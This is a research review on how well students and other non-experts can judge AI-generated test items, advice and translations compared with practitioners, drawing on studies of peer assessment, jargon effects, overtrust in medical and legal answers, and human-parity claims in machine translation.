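Universities often let students mark each other's work, and many studies have compared their marks with teachers' marks. Three meta-analyses of such studies put the average correlation between 0.63 and 0.69. At 0.69, one set of marks accounts for about half of the variation in the other. A correlation does not show whether students are more generous than teachers, because adding ten points to every mark the students gave would leave it unchanged.

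In the earliest meta-analysis, which covered 48 studies, students' marks were closer to teachers' marks when students gave a single overall judgement on criteria they understood well than when they marked several aspects separately. They were also closer for academic work than for professional practice. *Peer assessment in the digital age* (2016), a later meta-analysis, reports better agreement when students add written comments to their scores and when they help develop the criteria.

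These findings are encouraging for students who mark work on their own course, but they transfer less well to benchmark items in teaching, nursing or law, which represent professional practice. Overall marks can also hide errors that matter to a developer. If a student gives an essay two points too many for grammar and two too few for organisation, the total matches the teacher's and the grade is fair, but a developer checking whether the grammar criterion works would be misled. Student markers also usually take the criteria as given, while someone validating a rubric has to ask whether they are the right criteria.

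### Judging a question and answering it

Non-experts can also answer an item instead of judging it, and their answers may reveal faults that even experts overlook. *Looks good on paper* (2026) describes two studies of multiple-choice questions for university exams. In the first, 109 lecturers judged questions written by a language model to be about as good as questions written by people, and 45% of the questions they chose for a mock exam came from the model. In the second, 336 first-year students answered questions of both kinds, and the model's questions measured the students' ability less well overall.

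Test specialists describe a question mainly by its difficulty and its discrimination, which is how well it separates stronger students from weaker ones. A common model gives the probability of a correct answer as

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the student's ability, b is the difficulty of the question and a is its discrimination. A student whose ability equals the difficulty has an even chance. If a is large, the chance rises steeply with ability. If a is close to 0, strong and weak students do about equally well, and the question reveals little about either. A negative a means that weaker students do better, which can be a sign of a wrong answer key, since students who know the right answer lose the mark. A lecturer who reads the question can only guess at these values.

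Isley, Gilbert and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Quality of AI-Generated Exams*, found a more favourable result in 91 American college classes with nearly 1,700 students. In 71 classes, students took a ten-question exam that a language model had written from their course materials. In the other 20, all in statistics, they took questions from a practice paper for a national examination for school pupils. The model's questions had an average discrimination of 1.3, against 1.2 for the practice-paper questions, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The model's questions were easier, with an average difficulty of −0.45 against 0.35. With these averages, the formula gives a student of average ability about a 64% chance of answering one of the model's questions correctly, and about a 40% chance for a question from the practice paper.

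The two kinds of question went to different classes, mostly in different subjects, without random assignment. Isley and colleagues used an earlier test of general quantitative skills to put all the students on one scale, which works only if the students' ability stayed the same during the term or changed equally in both groups. A language model also chose which exam questions each statistics class received, so the comparison was not with an exam that a teacher had written for that class. *Looks good on paper* offers the fairer comparison, because the same students answered both kinds of question. The field study does show that model-written questions can separate stronger from weaker students in many real courses.

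In a smaller study, *Evaluating LLM-Generated Q&A Test*, Wróblewska, Grabek and colleagues (2025) gave 45 students a 22-question test that a language model had written for a university course. Experts rated the questions 4.5 out of 5 on average, and the students rated them 3.8. The students had a reason to be critical, because their comments counted towards their assessment. Wróblewska and colleagues conclude that the questions can match human-written ones, and they report an average discrimination of 0.75. However, the values in their table average about −0.13, and 10 of the 17 questions they could analyse have negative values.

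The data don't support the experts' high opinion of the questions, but these negative values are not firm evidence that the questions were bad. The analysis combined the students' answers with their star ratings to estimate a single trait, so "ability" may partly measure how generously a student rated the test. The estimates are also very uncertain because there were only 45 students.

### What a non-expert's failure shows

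Benchmark developers sometimes use non-experts' wrong answers as evidence that their questions are difficult. The best-known example is GPQA, a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry written by specialists. Zollicoffer, Vu and colleagues (2026) summarise its results in *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection*. Skilled non-experts answered 34% of the questions correctly, compared with the 25% expected from guessing, although they spent more than 30 minutes per question on average and could search the web. Experts, who had or were studying for a doctorate in the field, scored 65%, or 74% after discounting mistakes they identified in retrospect.

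The gap between expert and non-expert scores is good evidence that the questions require expertise, but the non-experts' low score alone does not show whether the answer key is right. If the key gives B but the correct answer is C, non-experts who guess will usually miss B, and anyone who works out the answer will choose C and be marked wrong. Faulty questions can therefore look difficult, and a developer who kept the questions that most non-experts failed would tend to keep the faulty ones too.

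In GPQA, the evidence that the answer key is correct comes from the experts' answers. GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions, includes only those that both expert checkers answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong. Two experts guessing independently among four options would both choose the same answer as a wrong key only once in 16 times. Their agreement with the key is therefore fairly strong support for it, unless they share a misconception with the person who wrote the question.

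When non-experts succeed, the result is easier to interpret. Either the question does not need the expertise it is meant to test, or its wording gives the answer away. Developers can apply the same idea to open-ended tasks. They could ask a student from another field and an experienced teacher to write the same lesson plan, then score both with the rubric. If the student's plan regularly scores as high as the teacher's, either the task needs little teaching experience or the rubric misses what the teacher added.

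### When experts are the worse judges

Experts can struggle to see what confuses a beginner because they no longer have to think about steps they once had to learn. *Expert Blind Spot* (Nathan, Koedinger and Alibali, 2001) describes a study in which 105 teachers ranked arithmetic and algebra problems from easiest to hardest for their students. The problems were presented as symbolic equations, equations in words, or short stories. Students who had completed a year of algebra solved fewer than 30% of the symbolic equations but more than half of the problems in words.

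High-school teachers expected the opposite, reasoning that a story problem must be harder because a student has to translate it into an equation and then solve the equation. Their ranking of the six problem types had a rank correlation of 0 with the students' results. The correlation was 0.73 for middle-school teachers, who had studied less mathematics. In *Expert blind spot among preservice teachers* (2003), a study of 48 trainee teachers, those who had studied more advanced mathematics were more likely to believe that students must master equations before they can solve story problems.

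These studies show that knowing a subject and knowing how beginners learn it are different kinds of expertise, so a developer should not assume that a rater who knows the subject also knows how beginners learn it. They do not show that people with no knowledge of teaching would do better. The middle-school teachers were practitioners too, and they may have predicted well because they worked with younger students rather than because they knew less mathematics. The correlations are also rough, because there were only six types of problem to rank.

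Students of the field may have the same blind spot. In *Teachers' and Researchers' Beliefs About the Development of Algebraic Reasoning*, Nathan and Koedinger (2000) found that predictions by teachers and educational researchers differed from students' results but closely matched the order implied by textbooks. A postgraduate who has learned about teaching mainly from books could make the same mistake with more confidence than someone from another field.

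Learners' own attempts are better evidence of what they find hard or clear than anyone's prediction. If an L2-Bench task asks for an explanation of the past tense for beginners, an experienced teacher can check that the grammar is right. To find out whether the explanation is clear, the developer could give it to several beginners and see whether they can then form the tense.

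## How non-experts judge content they cannot check

Raters can score content for correctness without knowing whether it is correct. Suppose the advice in a reference answer is that teachers should correct every mistake the moment a learner makes it, because this is the quickest route to fluency. A developer asks a student to rate the advice for correctness from 1 to 5. An experienced teacher could compare it with what happened in their own classes, but the student has to choose a rating without any such experience to draw on.

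The student can still judge how the answer reads. It may be clear, confident and well organised, use terms such as "automaticity", and seem to cover everything. The student gives it a 4 for these qualities, which the developer records as a score for correctness. The student has done what psychologists call attribute substitution, which means answering an easier question in place of a hard one. People often do this without noticing, so an honest rater may feel quite sure of the score.

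How well an answer is written is sometimes a good guide to whether it is right. A person who writes clearly and in detail about teaching grammar has often taught it, while someone who is bluffing tends to be vague. Language models weaken this connection because they can write just as fluently when they are wrong. If right and wrong answers are equally polished, a rater who judges polish will give them the same score. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), a study of errors in chatbots' answers, reports that evaluators became worse at recognising errors as the answers became more fluent and plausible.

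Other surface features have a similar effect. *People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena* cites earlier research that found people prefer explanations that are longer, give more causes, or add an empty label. For example, a learner may find an answer more satisfying if it says they panic when speaking because they have "speaking anxiety", even though the term only names the panic without explaining it.

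### What beginners notice in a problem

Beginners and experts pay attention to different things in the same text. In *Categorization and Representation of Physics Problems by Experts and Novices*, Chi, Feltovich and Glaser (1981) gave 24 textbook mechanics problems to eight advanced doctoral students and eight undergraduates who had just finished a semester of mechanics. Each person grouped the problems they would solve in similar ways, without solving them.

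The undergraduates sorted the problems by the objects and words in them. All eight grouped two problems about rotating disks, and seven grouped two problems about blocks on inclined planes. The doctoral students sorted by the law of physics that would solve the problem. Six of them paired two problems that looked quite different but both required conservation of energy.

The undergraduates made about as many groups as the doctoral students, and their groups hardly changed when they sorted the problems again. Their judgements were reliable, so carelessness does not explain why they missed what mattered for the solution. They spent only 12 minutes on the first sort, while the doctoral students spent 18.

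In a further test, Chi and colleagues wrote 20 problems that combined the same objects with different laws. One student who had taken a single mechanics course put two problems under "Conservation of Energy" because they mentioned energy, but solving them required conservation of momentum. A rater could make the same mistake with a rubric. The speaking-anxiety item in L2-Bench gives 5 points for raising awareness of self-efficacy, and a student rater might award them to any answer that contains that term.

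A fourth-year physics student sorted problems partly by physical law and partly by objects such as springs. This single case only illustrates what partial expertise can look like. Hardiman, Dufresne and Mestre, in *The relation between problem categorization and problem solving among experts and novices*, also found that experts and novices differ in degree. Novices relied mostly on surface features but could use principles, and experts did worse when problems with different solutions looked alike.

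These experiments show what a beginner is likely to look at, but not whether they would approve an incorrect text, because no participant had to decide whether a text was correct.

### Bad explanations with scientific padding

In 2008, the psychologist Deena Weisberg and colleagues asked 81 novices, 22 students in a cognitive neuroscience class and 48 neuroscience experts to rate explanations of psychological findings. The good explanations gave a reason for the finding, while the bad ones repeated it in other words. The researchers added a statement about the brain that explained nothing to some explanations of each kind. *Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect* (Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues, 2024) describes these experiments and reports two new ones.

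One of the findings was the "curse of knowledge", in which people who know a fact overestimate how many others know it. The good explanation was that people have trouble switching to someone else's point of view. The bad one only restated the finding, saying that people make more mistakes when they judge what others know. The padding mentioned brain scans and "frontal lobe brain circuitry".

Novices, students and experts all preferred the good explanations. Padding raised the ratings that novices and students gave to the bad explanations, but it did not do this for experts, who rated good explanations lower when they contained padding.

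The result for students is the most relevant to a benchmark that postgraduates check. They had begun to study neuroscience, yet irrelevant neuroscience still improved their opinion of a bad explanation. Perhaps students learn to recognise a field's vocabulary before they learn what it can explain. A postgraduate in education could similarly overrate a weak lesson plan that uses terms such as "scaffolding" or "formative assessment".

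Later experiments broadly support the effect, but it is modest. In experiments with 385 college students, Fernandez-Duque, Evans and colleagues (2015) found that irrelevant neuroscience raised the ratings of both good and bad explanations, and that adding brain images made no further difference. In an online study of 430 people, Väth and colleagues found that irrelevant neuroscience had the most effect on those with the least expertise. Good explanations averaged 0.89 on a scale from −3 to 3, only slightly above the 0.20 average for bad ones. Even some people with senior posts in neuroscience or related fields gave bad explanations a 2 or a 3.

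Väth and colleagues also report a contrary result. Between 2008 and 2022, 887 undergraduates in biology and biochemistry each rated one explanation of the curse of knowledge from −2 to 2. Padding lowered the good explanation's average rating from 0.83 to 0.28 and raised the bad one's only slightly, from −0.04 to 0.07. However, the researchers used only one example, and the pattern became stable only after about 400 students had taken part. A class of 22 or a pilot of 39 could easily mislead about how students in general respond.

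Cruz and Lombrozo (2025), in *How laypeople evaluate scientific explanations containing jargon*, ran nine experiments with 6,698 people to investigate why technical words can make circular explanations more satisfying. One circular explanation of why some sweets give off light when crushed was "Because candy is crushed, this can result in visible light". Another version added colliding "charged leptons" and "electromagnetic waves" but was still circular. Across several topics, adding jargon to circular explanations raised average satisfaction from about 2.8 to 3.5. Complete explanations in plain words averaged 4.4.

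People noticed the gap in a circular explanation when the wording was plain, but when it contained jargon, they assumed that the jargon filled the gap, even though they did not understand it. Invented words such as "dryholysis" had the same effect, so the readers cannot have been learning anything from the terms. Their satisfaction fell after they tried to explain the phenomenon themselves, presumably because they discovered that they couldn't.

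Circular explanations are easier to spot than many of the errors in a benchmark, because a careful reader can find the fault without knowing the subject. But if a reference answer gives the wrong age at which children can usually learn a grammar rule, nothing in the text shows that it is wrong. Experiments with circular explanations may therefore underestimate how often non-experts accept factual errors.

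### Medical answers of high and low accuracy

Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, studied 300 non-experts reading medical advice. They took 150 questions and doctors' answers from an online health service and had a language model answer the same questions. Four physicians judged whether each of the model's answers was accurate, and the researchers used these judgements to class 56% as high-accuracy and 44% as low-accuracy. They selected 30 answers of each kind and 30 from doctors.

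About 100 people took part in each of three experiments, and each person saw ten answers. In the first experiment, participants guessed whether a doctor or an AI system had written each answer. They were right about half the time, no better than chance, and they were about as confident when wrong as when right.

In the second experiment, participants judged the answers without being told the source. They said whether each answer was valid and rated its other qualities from 1 to 5.

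| Judgement | Doctor's answer | High-accuracy AI answer | Low-accuracy AI answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 81% | 95% | 87% |
| Easy to understand | 3.97 | 4.58 | 4.48 |
| Trustworthy | 3.85 | 4.26 | 4.06 |
| Complete and satisfactory | 3.55 | 4.03 | 3.77 |
| Would follow the advice | 3.68 | 4.00 | 3.85 |

Participants accepted 87% of the low-accuracy AI answers as valid. They rated the high-accuracy answers a little better on every measure, but they rated the low-accuracy answers about as highly as the doctors' answers and found them significantly easier to understand. Length does not explain this, because the AI answers were slightly shorter on average. Some of the doctors' answers contained typing errors and abrupt sentences, which may have put readers off.

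MIT Media Lab's research summary, *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy*, emphasises people's willingness to follow potentially harmful advice. The evidence for this is weaker, because participants only imagined themselves as patients and their willingness to follow the advice did not differ significantly between the three kinds of answer.

The physicians' accuracy judgements also call for some caution. An answer could be labelled low-accuracy because most physicians chose "maybe", so not every such answer was plainly wrong. The physicians also appear to have known that they were judging AI answers. Three of them went on to rate the doctors' answers, and they gave the AI answers significantly lower marks than the doctors' for accuracy, strength and completeness. Six other physicians, who did not know the source of each answer, found no significant difference.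 If knowing the source made the original physicians harsher, some of the low-accuracy answers were better than their label, and the non-experts made fewer mistakes than were counted.

Non-experts also respond to source labels. In the third experiment, participants trusted the high-accuracy AI answers more when the researchers said a doctor had written them. *Label Over Logic?* (2026) reports that labels also biased people's judgements of arguments containing logical fallacies. A developer who wants ratings of the content should therefore hide its source from both practitioners and students.

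Shekar and colleagues used GPT-3, a language model from 2020. Current models make fewer medical errors, so a non-expert who approves everything they write will be right more often, but will be no better at finding the remaining errors. Shekar and colleagues expect the same pattern with newer models, but their experiments cannot confirm it.

### Legal advice and advice about abuse

Two studies used newer models, although neither directly tested whether non-experts can detect errors. In *Objection Overruled!*, Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues (2024) collected answers to 18 questions about British traffic, planning and property law from three lawyers and from GPT-4o. They asked people in the United Kingdom to rate, from 1 to 9, how confident they would feel acting on each answer. Fifty people who did not know the sources gave the AI answers an average of 7.23 and the lawyers' answers 6.74. In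 a repeat with 78 new participants, the preference for the AI answers was smaller but still significant (7.08 against 6.82). Another 50 people, who knew the sources, showed no significant preference.

The participants preferred the AI answers, although these were shorter than the lawyers' answers (124 words on average, compared with 170) and scored as harder to read. Schneiders and colleagues suggest that people may have mistaken complexity for quality. They also point out that lawyers tend to hedge while language models often sound certain. The experiments did not test either explanation.

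They did not check whether the advice was accurate either, so the ratings do not prove that people preferred worse advice. One of the published examples shows what a lay reader could miss. A homeowner writes that the council has refused planning permission for a metal fence and insisted on plain timber. GPT-4o accepts this and advises the homeowner to comply. The lawyer explains that a fence normally needs no planning permission if it meets certain requirements on height, not material or colour, although stricter rules can apply in places such as conservation areas. A reader who does not know this has no reason to question the AI answer, which cites two Acts of Parliament and recommends consulting a professional.

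In *Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse*, Prakash, Almansoori and colleagues (2026) had experts assess answers to people whose partners had used technology to monitor or harass them. The answers came from GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and two chatbots designed for survivors of abuse. The experts judged 81% of the answers ineffective, inaccurate or incomplete, and found that 60% left out critical safety warnings. In eight cases, for example, GPT-4o responded to worries about spyware on a phone by recommending a VPN, which hides internet traffic from outsiders but does not remove spyware.

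The researchers also asked 114 survivors whether they could act on the answers, and some found the answers too long or hard to follow. A high rating on this question would be poor evidence that an answer is accurate, because people can also act on bad advice. For example, someone worried about spyware may find it easy to install a VPN, even though a VPN doesn't remove spyware. The models are much newer than GPT-3 but no longer current.

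### Why an objection can be worth more than approval

The figures from Shekar and colleagues show why approval and rejection carry different weight. Suppose a developer has 100 AI answers in the proportions that the physicians found, so 56 are high-accuracy and 44 are low-accuracy. Non-experts who behave like the participants would respond as follows:

| | Approved | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
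| High-accuracy answers | 53 | 3 | 56 |
| Low-accuracy answers | 38 | 6 | 44 |
| Share with low accuracy | 42% | 67% | 44% |

Before anyone rates an answer, it has a 44% chance of being low in accuracy. Approval by a non-expert lowers this only to 42%, so the developer learns almost nothing from it. Rejection raises it to 67%, which is a good reason for an expert to check the answer. But non-experts would reject only 6 of the 44 low-accuracy answers in every 100, so a developer who corrected only the rejected answers would leave 38 low-accuracy answers in the benchmark. The 67% is also a rough estimate because it is based on only about 60 rejections in the experiment.

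These proportions will not carry over to other raters or subjects. To find out how many flaws its own raters miss, a developer has to compare their ratings with practitioners' judgements of the same items.

A rejection that comes with a reason gives the developer something to check, as the students' written comments on L2-Bench did. One of the questions to the lawyers in Schneiders's study concerned a man accused of breaking section 5(1)(a) of the "Road Traffic Offenses law". GPT-4o treated this name as correct and described the offence. The lawyer inferred that the notice must have meant the Road Traffic Regulation Act 1984, under which the offence is different. A student who looked for the law and could not find it would have a strong objection, which the developer could confirm in minutes.

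A rater can show that an answer contains a mistake by finding just one, but showing that it is correct requires checking every claim and considering what the answer leaves out. "I found nothing wrong" is informative only if the rater would probably have found a mistake had there been one. A student who has never taught could honestly say this about a lesson plan that would fail with any real class. An explanation from an AI system might not help, because the student would have to judge that too.

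The survivors' comments in the study by Prakash and colleagues also show why it is useful for raters to give reasons. Some, who had experienced this kind of abuse themselves, pointed out that an answer had not considered whether the abuse might escalate. An expert could use that comment to correct the answer.

### When non-experts reject good work

Non-experts can reject sound content because it is badly presented, as well as accept errors because they are presented well. In the experiment by Shekar and colleagues, non-experts rejected 19% of the doctors' answers, compared with 13% of the low-accuracy AI answers. Nobody established that all the doctors' answers were accurate, and physicians who did not know the sources rated the doctors' answers no higher than the AI answers. Even so, the result suggests that non-experts reject answers for reasons other than inaccuracy.

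Technical language can also count against an answer. Cruz and Lombrozo found that jargon made circular explanations more satisfying, but made complete ones less satisfying when it replaced plain words. Non-experts may therefore give a practitioner's precise answer a lower rating for using their profession's normal terms, and a weak answer a higher rating for using the same terms.

In the L2-Bench ratings, students gave lower average scores than practitioners for both authenticity and criteria, though the students rated an earlier version of the benchmark. These ratings do not support a general rule that students are more generous. The claim that non-experts accept too much is about errors they cannot detect, and a strict student may mark everything down by a point and still miss every mistake about teaching.

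Good professional practice can also look like a mistake. Many language teachers deliberately leave small errors uncorrected while a learner is practising speaking, because interruptions discourage the learner from talking. A student who reads a model conversation might object that the tutor ignored "I goed to the shop". Anyone can confirm from the transcript that the tutor did not correct the verb, but a practitioner has to decide whether the tutor should have. The answer may depend on whether the task was to practise fluency or the past tense.

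## How comparisons between systems change with the raters

Developers often care less about a system's exact score than about whether it beats another system. Some mistakes by non-expert raters do not affect this comparison, because the same raters judge both systems. If a student gives every answer half a point too much, both systems gain half a point and the difference between them stays the same. But raters may overlook one kind of fault more than another, and if the two systems differ in the kinds of fault they produce, the raters can prefer the worse system.

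### How the order can flip

Suppose two AI systems each write 100 lesson plans. Some plans have clarity faults, such as confusing instructions, which any careful reader can see. Others have teaching faults, such as an activity that depends on grammar the class has not learned, which only an experienced teacher is likely to notice. System A's plans contain 50 clarity faults and 20 teaching faults, while System B's contain 20 clarity faults and 80 teaching faults. All faults count equally.

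| Raters | Faults found in A | Faults found in B | Preferred system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practitioners who notice everything | 50 + 20 = 70 | 20 + 80 = 100 | A |
| Lenient raters who miss half of each kind | 25 + 10 = 35 | 10 + 40 = 50 | A |
| Non-experts who notice every clarity fault but only a quarter of the teaching faults | 50 + 5 = 55 | 20 + 20 = 40 | B |

The lenient raters make both systems look better and halve the gap between them, but they still rank A first. The non-experts reverse the order because they miss many of the teaching faults. If they notice a share d of those faults, they find 50 + 20d faults in A and 20 + 80d in B, so they prefer B whenever d is below 0.5. This reversal is possible only because B has fewer faults of the other kind. If A had fewer of both kinds, it would stay ahead however many teaching faults the raters missed.

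A rubric can cause the same reversal even if non-experts never compare the systems. Suppose students approve a model-drafted rubric without noticing that it has no criteria for teaching faults. An LLM judge that applies the rubric perfectly will count only the clarity faults and rank B higher.

### Claims that machines translate as well as people

Such comparisons are best documented in machine translation, because researchers there have repeatedly had professionals and non-professionals judge the same output. A translation can be inaccurate (it changes the meaning) or lack fluency (it reads unnaturally). Anyone who speaks the target language well can notice an awkward sentence, but finding a mistranslation requires carefully comparing the translation with the original.

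Microsoft researchers announced in 2018 that their system had reached "human parity" in translating news from Chinese into English. Bilingual crowd workers had scored single sentences from 0 to 100, and the scores for the system and for professional translators did not differ significantly. Toral, Castilho and colleagues (2018), in *Attaining the Unattainable?*, tested the claim again with two professional translators and three bilingual language technology researchers who were not translators. Each rater ranked a human translation, Microsoft's translation and Google's translation, and together they made 6,675 pairwise judgements on sentences from 49 news documents.

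For texts originally written in Chinese, the professionals and the non-translators both ranked the human translation first, Microsoft's second and Google's last. The gap between the first two was much wider in the professionals' rankings, which gave scores of 2.25 and 1.20, than in the non-translators', which gave 1.32 and 0.94. The non-translators' difference was not statistically significant. Five raters are too few to show how professionals and non-professionals differ in general, but the results show that a real difference can go undetected when the raters change, even if the order stays the same.

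The parity claim had another weakness besides the choice of raters. Half of the Chinese test sentences were translations from English, and translated text tends to be simpler. On those sentences, Toral and colleagues found no significant difference between the human translation and Microsoft's.

The crowd workers had also seen each sentence in isolation. Läubli, Castilho and colleagues (2020) showed in *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human–Machine Parity in Language Translation* that this can mislead professionals too. They asked professional translators whether the machine or the human translation better preserved the meaning. For single sentences, the translators chose the machine 49.5% of the time and the human 41.4%, which was not a significant difference. For whole documents, they chose the human translation significantly more often, 52% of the time compared with 37% for the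 machine. In one article, the machine called an event the "Ullambana Cultural Festival" in one sentence and the "Python Cultural Festival" in the next, an inconsistency that a rater who sees only one of the sentences cannot notice.

The annual Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) runs a competition between systems, and its 2019 results led to further claims of parity and even superiority. Toral (2020), in *Reassessing Claims of Human Parity and Super-Human Performance in Machine Translation*, compared translators with non-translators who had an advanced knowledge of the source language. The results differed by language:

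- From English into Russian, four translators and two non-translators both significantly preferred the human translation.
- From English into German, neither group had a significant preference. The two translators leaned slightly towards the human and the three non-translators towards the machine.
- From German into English, the two translators preferred the human translation to the machine's (46% to 34% and 57% to 35%), while the only non-translator preferred the machine's by 66% to 19%.

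In the German-to-English comparison, the translators preferred the human translation, while the only non-translator preferred the machine translation. This reversal depends on that one rater and on which human translation Toral used. When Toral used a different one, the translators had no significant preference, while the non-translator still preferred the machine translation.

### Professionals who mark every error

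Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, made the comparison on a much larger scale. They used 1,418 passages translated from English into German and 2,000 from Chinese into English for the 2020 WMT competition. Each passage had ten translations, two or three of them by people. For each language pair, six professional translators read the passages in context and marked the errors, with three assigned to each passage. A major error usually added 5 points and a minor one 1 point, so a lower score is better.

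The professionals found a large gap between human and machine translations. Human translations into German scored between 0.75 and 1.41, and the best machine scored 2.02. For Chinese into English, the human translations scored 3.43 and 3.62, and the best machine scored 5.03. The competition's ratings, which came from crowd workers for Chinese into English, had put one of these human translations last of nine. Freitag and colleagues report that the competition's scores correlated weakly with the professionals' for German and negatively for Chinese.

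These two sets of ratings differed in method as well as raters. Freitag and colleagues therefore also asked crowd workers and a separate group of professionals to score the translations on the same scale from 0 to 6. The table shows, based on the published rankings, how often each set of ratings ordered two versions the same way as the detailed error marking. Guessing would match the error marking 50% of the time.

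| Ratings | English to German | Chinese to English |
|---|---|---|
| WMT competition, 0 to 100 | 64% | 50% |
| Crowd workers, 0 to 6 | 91% | 60% |
| Professionals, 0 to 6 | 98% | 98% |

The Chinese results are strong evidence that the choice of raters mattered, because the crowd workers and professionals used the same scale on the same texts. The professionals did have an advantage, though, with three ratings per passage to the crowd's one. For German, the crowd workers ranked the translations mostly in the right order but rated the machines almost as highly as people. They put the best human translation only 0.20 points above the best machine translation, while the professionals put it 1.21 points above.

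The competition's German ratings came from researchers and translators, yet they matched the error marking less well than the crowd workers' ratings did. This may be partly because there were too few of them, on average fewer than one for every two passages. Better-qualified raters do not guarantee a better ranking if they rate too few passages. Freitag and colleagues estimate that a reliable ranking needs about 950 professional ratings per system for English to German and about 3,700 for Chinese to English.

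The ratings of one of the German versions suggest that non-professionals penalise some translations more than others. Linguists had produced this version by rewording an existing human translation as freely as they could. The professionals ranked it above every machine translation, the crowd workers ranked it fifth, and it came last in the competition's ranking. Freitag and colleagues conclude that crowd workers prefer literal translations, which are easier to rate. This preference favours any system that translates word for word.

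The German results also include two systems that resemble A and B. eTranslation scored better on fluency errors (0.56, against 0.61 for a system from Tohoku University and its partners) but worse on accuracy errors (1.78 against 1.40). Raters who noticed every fluency error would prefer eTranslation only if they missed at least about 87% of the accuracy errors. The crowd workers, like the professionals, preferred the Tohoku system. Raters can therefore miss many errors of one kind without changing which system wins, if the other system has only a small advantage in the errors they notice.

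### How translation evaluation works now

Error marking has since become standard at WMT. In *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025) report that raters for most languages marked each error as minor or major and then scored the passage from 0 to 100. The raters could see the surrounding document, and two people rated each passage. For two language pairs, professional translators also classified each error by type.

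The raters, whom the organisers call professionals, had varied backgrounds. Translators with 3 to 25 years of experience rated Icelandic, while the raters for translations from and into Czech included linguists, researchers and students. For six other languages, the organisers used bilingual workers who had performed well on a paid online platform. A difference between two languages' scores may therefore partly reflect who rated them.

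For 2026, WMT (2026) announced "contrastive" evaluation, in which raters see several translations of the same text together. *Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) tested this with professional translators on English-to-Japanese translations. Showing three versions at once instead of one cut the average time per passage from 78 to 54 seconds and the average difference between two raters' scores from 20 to 17 points out of 100. Professionals can also evaluate translations on a large scale outside the WMT competition. For *What Does LLM Refinement Actually Improve?*, a 2026 study of literary translation, professional translation companies assessed more than a million translated words.

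Machine translation has improved enough that professionals no longer always prefer human translations. At WMT in 2025, human translations were in the top group for only six of 15 language pairs. In the experiment by Zouhar and colleagues, two machine systems scored above the human translator.

Better-qualified raters can now change a comparison in the machine's favour. In *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation*, Popov, Negodin and colleagues (2026) had 13 professional translators reassess English-to-Russian translations from the 2024 competition. The original raters spent about 34 seconds on each passage and found an average of 0.65 errors, while the professionals spent more than six minutes and found 4.66. With errors weighted by severity, the human translation ranked first in the original assessment but behind two machine systems in the professionals' assessment. Popov and colleagues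 suggest that the best machines may now be more accurate than human translators but still less fluent.

The professionals also used a more detailed marking scheme, so their expertise was not the only difference. But a third group used nearly the same procedure as the original raters and still found 3.34 errors per passage, spending about two and a half minutes on each. These raters had advanced English but were not required to have translation experience. Time and care may therefore explain much of the apparent effect of expertise.

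Professional judgement is also imperfect. Almaghout, Federmann and Gao (2026) found in *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* that the errors marked by different human annotators overlapped only about half the time. One professional's verdict on one passage is therefore weak evidence, though a ranking averaged over enough passages can still be dependable.

### When lay readers are the audience

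Checking the original can often settle a disagreement about a translation. Fiction has no such source, so experts and lay readers who disagree about a story may both be right.

In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) asked 28 writers from leading American creative-writing programmes to imitate 50 well-known authors in excerpts of up to 450 words. They gave three language models the same instructions, and also trained versions of one model on the complete works of 30 of the authors. The 28 writers and 516 college-educated general readers then chose between human and AI excerpts without knowing which was which, and no writer judged their own work.

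The table shows how often each group chose the AI excerpt. The figures for the models that only received instructions are calculated from the published odds ratios. For writing quality, these ratios were 0.13 for the trained writers and 1.82 for the general readers.

| AI excerpt and question | Trained writers | General readers |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions only: which is better written? | 27% | 57% |
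| Instructions only: which is closer to the author's style? | 29% | 51% |
| Trained on the author's works: which is better written? | 58% | 70% |
| Trained on the author's works: which is closer to the author's style? | 74% | 80% |

When the models only received instructions, the two groups had opposite preferences between the human and AI excerpts. Once a model had trained on an author's books, both groups preferred the AI excerpts, though general readers preferred them by a wider margin.

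The trained writers' preference for human work may partly reflect a shared taste, because the people who wrote those excerpts came from similar programmes. The general readers' agreement on quality, corrected for chance, was only 0.08, compared with 0.41 for the writers, so the 57% is a slight average preference among people who mostly disagreed.

Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025), in *The Reader is the Metric*, argue that the quality of a story depends on who is reading. They analysed 101 readers' ratings of 1,471 stories from five existing datasets and estimated which features of a text predicted each reader's preferences. The readers fell into two groups. One, mostly non-experts, gave more weight to readability and rich vocabulary, while the other, mostly experts, gave more to how themes and emotions develop. However, each dataset had its own stories and generally one kind of reader, so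 some of the difference between the groups may come from the stories.

Whether the general readers are wrong depends on the claim being tested. Chakrabarty and colleagues wanted to know whether AI writing could compete with authors' books for sales, and they regard the general readers as broadly representative of book buyers. For that question, the general readers' choices are the better evidence. If a developer claims that a model writes as well as a trained novelist by the profession's standards, the writers' judgements matter more.

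Another useful question is whether raters would change their minds if they learned what they had missed. Someone who prefers a fluent translation would probably reject it after learning that it reverses the meaning of the original. But someone who enjoyed a story need not enjoy it less because a novelist finds it full of clichés. Teaching materials can raise questions of both enjoyment and accuracy. A learner is the best judge of whether a grammar explanation was pleasant to read, but would not want to keep it after learning that the rule was wrong.

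### Weather forecasts and the effect of better texts

Lay people and experts sometimes agree. In *Are Experts Needed in Human Evaluation?*, Reiter (2023) recalls a 2009 evaluation of weather forecasts in which the two groups gave broadly similar results. Lay raters may have done well because forecasts are only partly technical and most people have long experience of using them. Reiter contrasts forecasts with complex clinical notes, which lay people could not be expected to evaluate.

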